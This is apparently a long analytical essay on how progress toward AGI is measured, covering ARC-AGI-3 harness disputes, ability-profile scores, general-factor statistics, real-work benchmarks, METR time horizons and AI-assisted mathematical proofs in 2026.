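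Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose much faster. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent in the spring and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 0.18 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The later results depend heavily on the harness. Unless marked otherwise, the scores below are percentages on ARC Prize's unpublished games.

| Model | Released | Standard harness | With the company's memory features |
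|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8 | 38.3 (public games) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3 | 100 |

Fable's 97.7 comes from a list that doesn't specify the harness, but the list's scores for Argon and both versions of Astra are the memory-assisted ones. Fable leads with the standard harness, while GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the memory-assisted one.

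### What the harnesses preserve

In these games, each move is a new request to the model, so it can use only the information that the harness sends it or keeps available from earlier moves.

The standard harness is the same for every company's models. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it supplies all the information needed to solve a game and carries forward any notes the model keeps. It doesn't preserve the model's private reasoning. In July, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters.

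The other set-up, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it preserves the private reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When the conversation gets too long, the adapter condenses older material instead of deleting it, a process OpenAI calls compaction. On the public games, the two features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3 to 38.3 percent and cut its output tokens to about a sixth.

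OpenAI has a good argument for counting this memory as part of the system. It trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and uses the same features in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. Human testers also remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. The adapter contains no information about the games, so it can't supply the kind of built-in skill that Chollet warned about. Chollet's formula also supports OpenAI's argument. It describes a learner whose internal state changes after each piece of feedback, and deleting most of that state between moves handicaps the learner.

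ARC Prize argues that the standard harness allows a direct comparison between companies, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. That is a reasonable requirement, since deciding what to write down is a useful skill. In the standard harness, Astra invented a compact notation for its notes, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a planned series of changes to coloured mechanisms. Outsiders can read these notes, but they can't inspect the reasoning that the adapter preserves.

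Chollet has accepted a compromise. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allows general-purpose settings available to every customer. He grants that using different settings for different companies may make comparisons unfair, but considers this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result.

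This seems the right dividing line. The adapter result better shows whether Astra, as OpenAI sells it, can learn these games, while the standard result is better for comparing it with a rival under identical conditions. A third set-up, PRO-LONG, went further and let Astra write and run programs. In tu93, Astra wrote one program to find its way through the maze, then added others for fighting and for predicting the patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined work of a model and its tools, because the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

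Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although the scores came from different harnesses. She is right that this exaggerates the difference between the models. With the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent and Astra scored 62.7 percent, which is still a very large difference.

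Her headline claim goes too far. Its best support is that Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter even when ARC Prize set the model's reasoning effort to "none", 34 points above its highest standard score. But GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had the same two memory features in OpenAI's test and reached only 38.3 percent. The public games in that test were probably no harder than the hidden ones, since Sol did better on them with the standard harness too. Good memory was necessary but not sufficient for a nearly perfect score.

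### How efficiently Astra learned

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected models to remain less action-efficient than people, needing far more exploration even when they could finish a game. With the adapter, however, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. A typical person among those who completed the levels would beat the median on about half of them. In an analysis that Chollet reviewed before publication, ARC Prize now says frontier models tend to perform within the human range once they work out a game's mechanics.

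This is some of the best evidence against Goertzel's view that language models handle only a closed set of tasks. Astra had to work out each hidden game's rules and goal by playing it, without instructions. Remembered solutions can't explain its results unless the games were much less novel than ARC Prize intended.

Action counts measure only the experience a system gains inside a game. They leave out priors, including whatever an LLM learned in training. In an invented example, a person starts a game with priors of 0.3 and needs experience of 0.4, while a model starts with priors of 0.6 and needs experience of 0.2. The model learns from half as much play, but its priors and experience add up to 0.8, compared with 0.7 for the person. By Chollet's formula, the model is the less efficient learner, even before any adjustment for difficulty.

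Nobody has measured these quantities for Astra. In 2019 Chollet recommended that tests like his exclude systems with more built-in knowledge than the tests assume. Strictly applied, this rule might exclude every large language model. But his formula counts only knowledge relevant to the task, so having read Shakespeare would barely affect a model's priors for a maze game. Adult testers also bring years of experience with games, maps and machines. Astra's result therefore shows how much practice it needs on a new game, but doesn't address Bach's complaint about how much text it needed beforehand.

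People did much better on cost, another kind of efficiency. Astra's 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Chollet's formula covers information but not money, energy or computing power, although he suggested that other versions could include them. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that systems with similar accuracy on ARC can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

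Some researchers have built systems that try to solve the grid puzzles with very little prior knowledge. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, describes a small network that started from random weights and trained for an hour and a half on the puzzles, with the test answers hidden. It solved 44 percent of the public evaluation puzzles. ARC Prize gave an award to CompressARC, which trains on one puzzle at a time, uses no outside data, and solves roughly 20 to 34 percent of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a program with no neural network that solves 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

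These systems learn from far less data than a language model, which makes them interesting by Chollet's standard despite their lower scores. They also show that a score on the grid puzzles reveals little about breadth. Vakde's network can't hold a conversation or add up a bill, and nobody would call it an AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the corresponding worry that the definition may end up measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle.

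### Practising for the test

Chollet wanted a test nobody could practise for, but ARC's puzzles turned out to be easier to practise for than he had hoped. The winning team of 2025 made heavy use of synthetic data, artificial examples generated for training. The company Poetiq built a system that had GPT-5.2 write and correct a program for each puzzle. An observer in The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* objects that this approach is specific to ARC-AGI and may not transfer to real work. Poetiq replied that the solver was specialised but that the larger system behind it was meant for general use.

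Such practice is legitimate in a competition, but it changes what a high score means. A system that has trained on thousands of similar puzzles has stronger priors, so a new puzzle is less difficult for it in Chollet's sense. *PotARCin* (2026) addresses a related doubt about whether a model that draws the right grid in the first version has learned a rule it can reuse in closely related cases.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles of the earlier versions with games, testing how far the skill shown on the puzzles extended. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 92.5 percent of ARC-AGI-2 but scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Poor memory explains part of the drop, but the score was still only 38.3 percent with OpenAI's settings. Later pairs of models had similar scores on the puzzles but very different scores on the games. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 both scored 96.5 percent on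 ARC-AGI-1 and were only 2.2 points apart on ARC-AGI-2, but they scored 2.55 and 72.44 percent, respectively, on ARC-AGI-3. The harnesses may have differed, but the gap is so wide that doing well on the puzzles clearly isn't enough to do well on the games.

The same suspicion now applies to the games. Developers can study the 25 public ones and write thousands more in the same style. This could teach a model to expect certain kinds of levels, controls and obstacles, though it wouldn't reveal the rules of the hidden games. No one can tell from Astra's published scores how much of its success came from such preparation. A surprise set of games in a very different format would be a better check than another perfect score on the current set.

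### Why ARC Prize doesn't call Astra an AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It calls Astra a "step-function change" in what frontier models can do, but says a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't prove AGI. The benchmark's games have a narrow format, their rules never involve chance, and each has a fixed goal. Much of what people learn to do isn't limited in these ways. A new manager, for instance, has to deal with colleagues who change their minds and with goals that nobody has stated precisely.

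ARC Prize announced its plans for new tests in advance, though someone who thinks AGI has arrived may suspect that it produces another whenever machines pass the last. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) reported in March, when every frontier model was below 1 percent, that the organisation intended to release a new version each year up to the fifth. ARC Prize also said at the launch that saturating the test wouldn't prove AGI. In The Decoder's *New ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows that humans still outperform LLMs*, about a preview of the games, the project team says that "as long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI". Closing the gap is therefore necessary for AGI but not sufficient, so withholding the label from Astra is consistent with both statements.

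The complaint applies more strongly to the way people use low scores. In a talk published by AI Engineer, Greg Kamradt, who leads ARC Prize, said its design strategy is to look for problems that people can solve and AI can't. AI will score low at first on a new version built this way because its designers picked tasks that AI fails. Such scores prove that a gap exists somewhere, but they don't show how large it is across everything that people can learn. A designer with the opposite aim could easily assemble a test on which every person scored near zero and Astra scored near 100.

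ARC Prize is working on ARC-AGI-4 and hopes to launch it in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas as well as known ones. ARC Prize accepts that frontier models can work through open problems once someone has formalised them, and cites the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which a mathematician produced with Claude. ARC Prize is also considering how to test recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself or its successors.

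Whether ARC-AGI-4 is a fair next step depends on how well ordinary people do on it. People could solve the tasks in all three existing versions without special training, which is why a machine's failure on them was informative. If that remains true of ARC-AGI-4, a low score for Astra's successors will show that they can't learn something people can. But a system could meet ARC Prize's own definition of AGI and still fail a test that requires inventions most people never make.

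## Scores across many abilities and the search for a general factor

ARC-AGI-3 tests one kind of learning in one format, but a claim of generality covers many kinds of ability. Researchers can check such a claim statistically by scoring a model on a list of abilities to see how much of the list it covers, or by comparing many models to see whether those that do well on one test also do well on others. The two methods seem to give opposite results. In 2025, GPT-5 scored little more than 50% across ten abilities, yet LLMs' scores on different tests are more closely correlated than people's.

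### The Levels of AGI grid

In November 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a grid for classifying AI systems. Its rows rank performance, and its columns separate narrow systems from general ones. They used it to classify that year's chatbots as "Emerging AGI".

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
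| 2. Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly (spelling and grammar) | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess) | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | Stockfish (chess) | None yet |

A system can be called "Emerging AGI" without passing a high threshold, because every AI system in the general column gets a name containing "AGI" unless it is a superintelligence. This level also compares a system with an unskilled person, while the higher levels compare it only with adults who have the relevant skill. A chatbot that writes clumsy French beats someone who knows no French, but to be Competent at French it would have to match the median French speaker. Morris and colleagues thought that "Competent AGI" best matched most earlier definitions,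 including Legg's, and no public system had reached it.

The label has confused even specialists. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute writes that the grid rates current systems as "Competent" narrow AI and not as any level of genuine AGI. But the grid lists them in both its narrow and general columns, as Competent for a few tasks and Emerging overall. Krakauer is still right if "genuine" AGI means what most people meant by AGI before 2023.

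Morris and colleagues placed the systems by judgement, called the placements approximate, and said that a clear classification would require a standard set of tasks. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (March 2026), a DeepMind group that included Morris and Legg, still saw no clear framework for measuring progress towards AGI, and proposed testing ten cognitive faculties.

### GPT-4 and GPT-5 on ten abilities

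In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, including Gary Marcus, had already turned a list of ten abilities into a single score. They defined AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult, and took the ten abilities from the theory behind most modern IQ tests. Each ability is worth 10 points, and 100 points means AGI.

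| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Neither model got any points for storing new memories, such as a shopping list mentioned the day before. Both also got none of the 4 points in the retrieval category for not making things up.

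Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 a zero for reasoning, while the "Sparks" report credited the same model with a form of general intelligence. The zero leaves room for some successes, because Hendrycks and colleagues give marks in whole points and call the model's reasoning negligible, not absent. Their reasoning category also requires problems that can't be solved by learned habits alone, and Bubeck's team could never be sure that the problems in "Sparks" met that condition.

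At least 12 of the 30 points GPT-5 gained came from handling images and sound. These gains broadened the model's abilities, but they have little to do with what people usually mean by intelligence. A deaf adult with perfect scores on everything else would lose up to 12 points, for hearing and working memory of sounds, but nobody would conclude that this person lacked general intelligence.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that two people can also give the same model different scores, because the framework describes tasks without fixing a set of questions. This is meant to let evaluators use the best tests available and rephrase questions a model may have seen in training.

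Hardly anyone seems to have scored the models of 2026 in this way. In August, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a November paper that uses the ten abilities, takes its scores from the 2025 table. The theorems that AI has proved since GPT-5 was scored include some of the year's most famous results, but they wouldn't raise the total because GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics.

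Astra's published results come from separate benchmarks. AGI Society's collection includes scores reported by OpenAI of 97.6 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of research mathematics; 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer; and 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of typing commands. The gaps between these scores may only reflect the difficulty of the tests rather than uneven abilities, because the percentages have no common human standard. AGI Society also notes that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on several other proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

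### How an average hides a missing ability

A system that scores 90 percent on all ten abilities has the same average as one that scores 100 percent on nine and zero on storing memories, even though the second system can't retain anything it learns. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about this case, which they call a form of "amnesia".

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a penalty for unevenness. It replaces the ordinary average with

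score(p) = (average of sᵖ)^(1/p)

where s is the score on each ability, as a fraction of full marks, and p controls how much a strong ability can make up for a weak one. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. When p is 0.5, the formula averages the square roots of the scores and squares the result, so the system with one missing ability gets 0.9², or 81 percent. As p approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. The first two rows below apply the method to the invented systems, and the others are Fourati's results, which use an earlier total of 58 for GPT-5.

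| System | Ordinary average (%) | Fourati's measure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent on every ability | 90 | 90 |
| 100 percent on nine, zero on one | 90 | 38 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 24 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 7 |

The penalty exposes the missing ability, but its size is partly arbitrary. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. With that substitute, GPT-5's geometric mean is 16 percent. If its score for storing memories were 1 percent instead of nearly zero, the geometric mean would be about 39 percent. Whole-point marks out of ten are too coarse to show such a small difference.

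Fourati supports the lower figure for GPT-5 by noting that it is close to the model's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were about 10 and 18 percent for two versions. Percentages from unrelated tests can easily agree by chance, and this agreement was unlikely to last, because ARC-AGI-2 puzzles don't require lasting memory and a model without it cannot score above 38 percent on Fourati's measure, however good it is at everything else. GPT-5.6 Sol later solved 92.5 percent of ARC-AGI-2.

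Whether 38 or 90 is the fairer score depends on what the system is for. Being unable to form lasting memories matters little for checking a proof but a great deal for working as a colleague. General intelligence may not require every ability, since people who can no longer form lasting memories may still converse, reason and calculate. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total. This seems better than any formula, because readers can then decide which gaps rule out AGI.

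### The general factor

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The correlation between two tests can range from −1 to 1, where 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Across a wide range of tests, the average correlation in people is about 0.45 to 0.50.

A general factor summarises this pattern by giving each person a single number, chosen to predict their scores on all the tests as well as possible. A test's loading is its correlation with that number. The square of the loading is the share of the differences in scores on that test that the factor accounts for, so a loading of 0.7 gives 49 percent. In people, the general factor typically accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the differences across a whole set of tests.

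*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) looked for the same pattern in LLMs. The final version of the study uses scores downloaded in March 2024 from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models, removed near-duplicates, which left 591, and compared these on 12 tests of mathematics, reading, common sense and specialised knowledge. Every correlation between tests was positive, and the average was 0.73. The tests' average loading on the general factor was 0.81, and that factor accounted for 66 percent of the differences in scores, well above the figure for people.

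Part of this strength comes from the tests. Half of them had hundreds or thousands of questions, so luck had little effect on the scores. Among the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The tests were also more alike than those in a full IQ battery, and none measured spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. For this reason Ilić and Gignac avoided the term "artificial general intelligence" and called the factor "artificial general ability".

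Other studies have mostly found that one dimension dominates. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that a single factor accounts for 75 percent of the differences among 156 models on ten benchmarks. It treats this partly as a defect of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 within the same category and only slightly lower, at 0.68, across categories.

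A 2023 study by Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors instead of one: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The *ADELE technical blog* cites this disagreement as a sign that existing sets of tests are unsuitable for discovering the structure of LLMs' abilities. The results may be compatible, because separate factors can be correlated. When Ilić and Gignac tried a two-factor model, the factors had a correlation of 0.78, which suggested a general factor behind both.

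In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI also found signs of a second dimension, though it was only borderline significant. Models high on this dimension are good at agentic tasks, in which they carry out a series of actions, but bad at vision and apparently at mathematics.

### Why the factor may not be inside any model

A general factor describes differences between models, so finding one doesn't show that any single model has a general ability. Three programs could look up answers in separate tables for law, chemistry and algebra, with the small program containing 10 percent of the answers in each subject, the medium one 50 percent and the large one 90 percent. Their scores would be perfectly correlated, and a general factor reflecting only how much each program stores would account for all the differences between them. Yet none of the programs could learn anything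 or use what it contains about law to answer a question about chemistry.

AI systems can also be versatile without showing a general factor. A thousand identical copies of a highly capable, versatile system would have no general factor, because there would be no differences in their scores to explain.

In Ilić and Gignac's sample of LLMs, the number of weights correlated at 0.54 with the general factor and accounted for roughly a quarter of the differences in that factor. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion weights and more gradually after that. Ilić and Gignac couldn't test the effect of training data because too few developers had published the details. Larger models usually train on more text, and text from the internet covers law, chemistry and algebra at once, so more of it should raise scores in all three even if the model learned each subject separately.

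The sample may have strengthened the factor. Ilić and Gignac relied heavily on similarities between models' names to find and remove near-duplicates, but developers can give very different names to models fine-tuned from the same original. The published statistics also suggest that the models fell into two groups on the history tests, one scoring not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing and the other scoring far higher. If one group can do the tests and the other mostly guesses, scores on almost any pair of tests will be strongly correlated.

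Epoch AI warns that comparing models released years apart also raises the correlations, because such models differ on almost any task. Krakauer measured this effect with 19 models and five benchmarks. One dimension accounted for 90 percent of the differences in scores at first and 77 percent after he removed the trend over time. Progress over time therefore explains some of the general factor but not most of it. Even models released on the same day can differ in size, training data and budget, though, so the 77 percent still isn't evidence of a general ability inside each model.

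Krakauer also argues that the general factor has been weakening as models specialise. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92 percent among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64 percent among those released from September 2024 on, when reasoning models appeared. But the later group has only four models, which he accepts is too few to confirm the change.

He also removed the general dimension from the five benchmarks and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign of specialisation hidden beneath the general factor, but the result is mostly arithmetic. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the general dimension, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average. A model that is above its average on one test must be below it on another, and with five tests the remaining correlations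 have to average about −0.25 whether or not the models have specialised.

A general factor can't reveal a gap that every model shares. If all models score zero on storing memories, that test doesn't distinguish between them and drops out of the analysis. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero on it in Hendrycks and colleagues' results. The two methods therefore don't conflict, because models can rank in nearly the same order on every test that separates them and still all lack the same ability.

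The same limitation applies to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on one scale using the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The method estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can compare models that took different tests. On this index, GPT-5 scores 150, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7, and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 162.5. The scores show clear progress since Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5, but they don't show whether the newer models have filled the gaps in its profile. Fable 5's score is 8 percent higher than GPT-5's, but that doesn't mean Fable 5 is 8 percent more capable. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 115 to 130.

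### Intelligence or achievement?

Ilić and Gignac distinguish intelligence, which they define as the capacity to complete new tasks, from achievement, which is expertise that a system has already acquired. They point to a dispute about Watson, the IBM computer that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The psychologist Douglas Detterman argued that the win didn't establish true intelligence, because IBM had designed Watson for that quiz. He proposed a new set of IQ tests, written by experts, that a computer would have to take without its programmers adding data or methods for the tests.

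LLMs partly meet that condition, since developers know they shouldn't train models on the tests. But Ilić and Gignac's tests were public and mostly familiar and school-like, and they acknowledge that even the tests meant to measure reasoning about new problems didn't measure it very well. In an earlier paper, Gignac and Eva Szodorai had argued that LLMs might show only "artificial achievement". Ilić and Gignac's results from 591 models left that question open.

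More correlations of the same kind wouldn't settle the question either, because both explanations predict them. A developer who invests more in training can expect better scores on every test, whether the model has become a better learner or has only acquired more expertise. Scores on unfamiliar tasks, such as ARC-AGI-3's games, are more informative. To find out whether one model's abilities support one another, researchers have to change that model, as Reed and colleagues did when they varied Gato's pretraining.

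## Evidence from paid work and research

Most of the tests described so far had clear instructions and answers that were quick to mark. Paid work often has neither. A client may not know exactly what they want, and the result has to be good enough to use. If high test scores reflect a general ability, models should also be able to do most of the work people are paid to do at a computer.

### Freelance projects

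*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI agents on real projects that freelancers had completed for paying clients. The projects come from fields such as architecture, product design, video animation and game development. An agent gets the client's brief and files. Human judges compare its result with the freelancer's, and the project counts as a success only if they find the agent's work at least as good.

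When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. Many failures were basic. Agents handed in damaged files, videos that stopped far too early, and drawings of a house that changed shape from one view to the next.

Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported that the model scored 41.3 percent at a high effort setting, compared with about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 still failed nearly three in five projects. The score doesn't show how badly it failed, because a slightly dull logo and an unusable file both count as failures. The index also leaves out jobs that depend on talking with the client, such as tutoring.

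Fable's lead was much smaller on AA-Briefcase, another test of office work, where it met 66.1 percent of the marking criteria and its rivals met between 52 and 62 percent. Partial credit probably explains much of the difference between the two tests' results, since a model can meet most of the criteria for a job and still leave out something the client needs.

By the standard of Morris and colleagues, 41.3 percent is too low for "Competent AGI", the level of the median skilled adult. But the index compares the agent with an architect on one project and an animator on the next. Few architects can animate, so quite possibly no single freelancer would reach 41.3 percent across all the fields. The result is good evidence of breadth, though the agent's work is still often below professional level.

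### Work inside research organisations

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. The staff marked the models' work by the standards they apply to one another. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average score of 65 percent. The researcher Anson Ho had earlier tried to hand over his own tasks to AI, which failed all of them.

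In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including the two in the title, which had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. None of the six met the standard for an employee. They think benchmarks overstate what models can do, partly because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade and partly because developers sometimes train models for them.

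OpenAI has a larger supply of real tasks, since its researchers hand work to coding agents every day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the agents finish without human help. The tasks are grouped by how long a person would probably need, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Time a person would need | Completed unaided, March 2026 (%) | Completed unaided, October 2026 (%) |
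|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23 | 46 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13 | 35 |

In March, the odds of success on the longer tasks were half those on the shorter ones (0.15 against 0.30). In October, they were only about a third lower (0.54 against 0.85). The kind of work seems to matter more than its length. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs (watching a model's progress in training and spotting problems), but only 25 percent of the time at writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

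The figures also cover only unaided work, leaving out tasks that agents finished with a person's help, and OpenAI still described humans as central to AI development, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

### Task length and reliability

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses task length to measure ability. METR has more than a hundred tasks, mostly involving software. For most of them, it hires skilled professionals to do the work and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than the time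 the model takes, which is usually much shorter than a person's.

The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 percent horizon, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For GPT-5, METR's horizons were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two values make b about 0.81, and the rest of the curve follows:

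| Time a person needs | GPT-5's predicted success (%) |
|---|---|
| About 30 seconds | 99 |
| 25 minutes | 80 |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50 |
| 8 hours | 26 |

The top row is an extrapolation, because METR would need many more very short tasks to measure a 99 percent horizon accurately. But the drop from over two hours to 25 minutes comes from METR's own estimates. Which figure to use depends on how serious a mistake would be. A tool that works half the time may suit a programmer who can check an answer in a minute, but it would not suit a company running its payroll.

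A model's chance of success can also vary widely between tasks that are as long as its 50 percent horizon. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of its unreliability therefore depended on the task, which made it predictable in principle.

Newer models have much longer horizons, but the estimates have become rough. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon at about 12 hours in March, up from about five hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks that long. Around that time, the longest 80 percent horizon for any model was about 1 hour 10 minutes. When METR added an early version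 of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR therefore needed harder tasks. It published its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse where success was a matter of judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

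Even a very long horizon on software tasks would not amount to general ability. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. It also found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders look at the whole result instead of running automatic checks.

### Specialisation or a lack of generality?

The gap between 79 percent and 25 percent at OpenAI can look like a lack of generality, on the view that an agent that can follow a training run and has read a great deal about serving code should be able to write serving code. Models also seem to improve most where developers train them hardest. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and reinforcement learning can reward the right ones. This resembles the argument that breadth comes from the training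 data, except that the data here are practice problems instead of internet text.

The other reading is that models are specialised in the way people are. A radiologist who can't do tax law is still considered generally intelligent. Models also differ in their strengths. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall on Epoch's indexes but trailed it on software engineering by 164 to 167. OpenAI's two percentages also lack a human comparison. Serving code may be harder than monitoring for people too, and only a trial with engineers working outside their speciality could show whether the agents' performance is more uneven than people's.

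Specialisation explains the differences between Astra and Fable well, but it is less able to explain weaknesses that the leading models share, which may include poor judgement. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, gave several examples after trying Fable 5.2 before its release. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he defines AGI as matching most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, and considers the model "almost" there.

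He asked the model to turn a small keyboard with light-up keys into a games console. He could find no public instructions, so the model read the code of the apps that control the keyboard and wrote six games, which worked on the first try. This is good evidence that the model can cope with something new, though the task was in programming, its strongest area.

The model had more trouble with a website about a famously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick found no major factual errors, but the first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests, and the second was a children's game in which the visitor rang bells. The model also explained the rhythm and wording of poems without considering what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem in minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but noticed none of them itself.

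A human designer might also need several drafts, and Mollick admits that he can't always tell a weakness in the model from a difference in taste or a vague request. But his examples suggest why a model might fail a freelance project that it could have completed with feedback. In the Remote Labor Index, no client points out problems, so the agent has to notice them itself.

### The proofs of 2026

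Mathematics is where models have gone furthest beyond what people had already written. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI presented this as the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). In September, the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium problems with a million-dollar prize. The problem is whether the equations for a flowing liquid can break down, and the prize version allows smooth outside forces on the fluid, according to Quanta Magazine.

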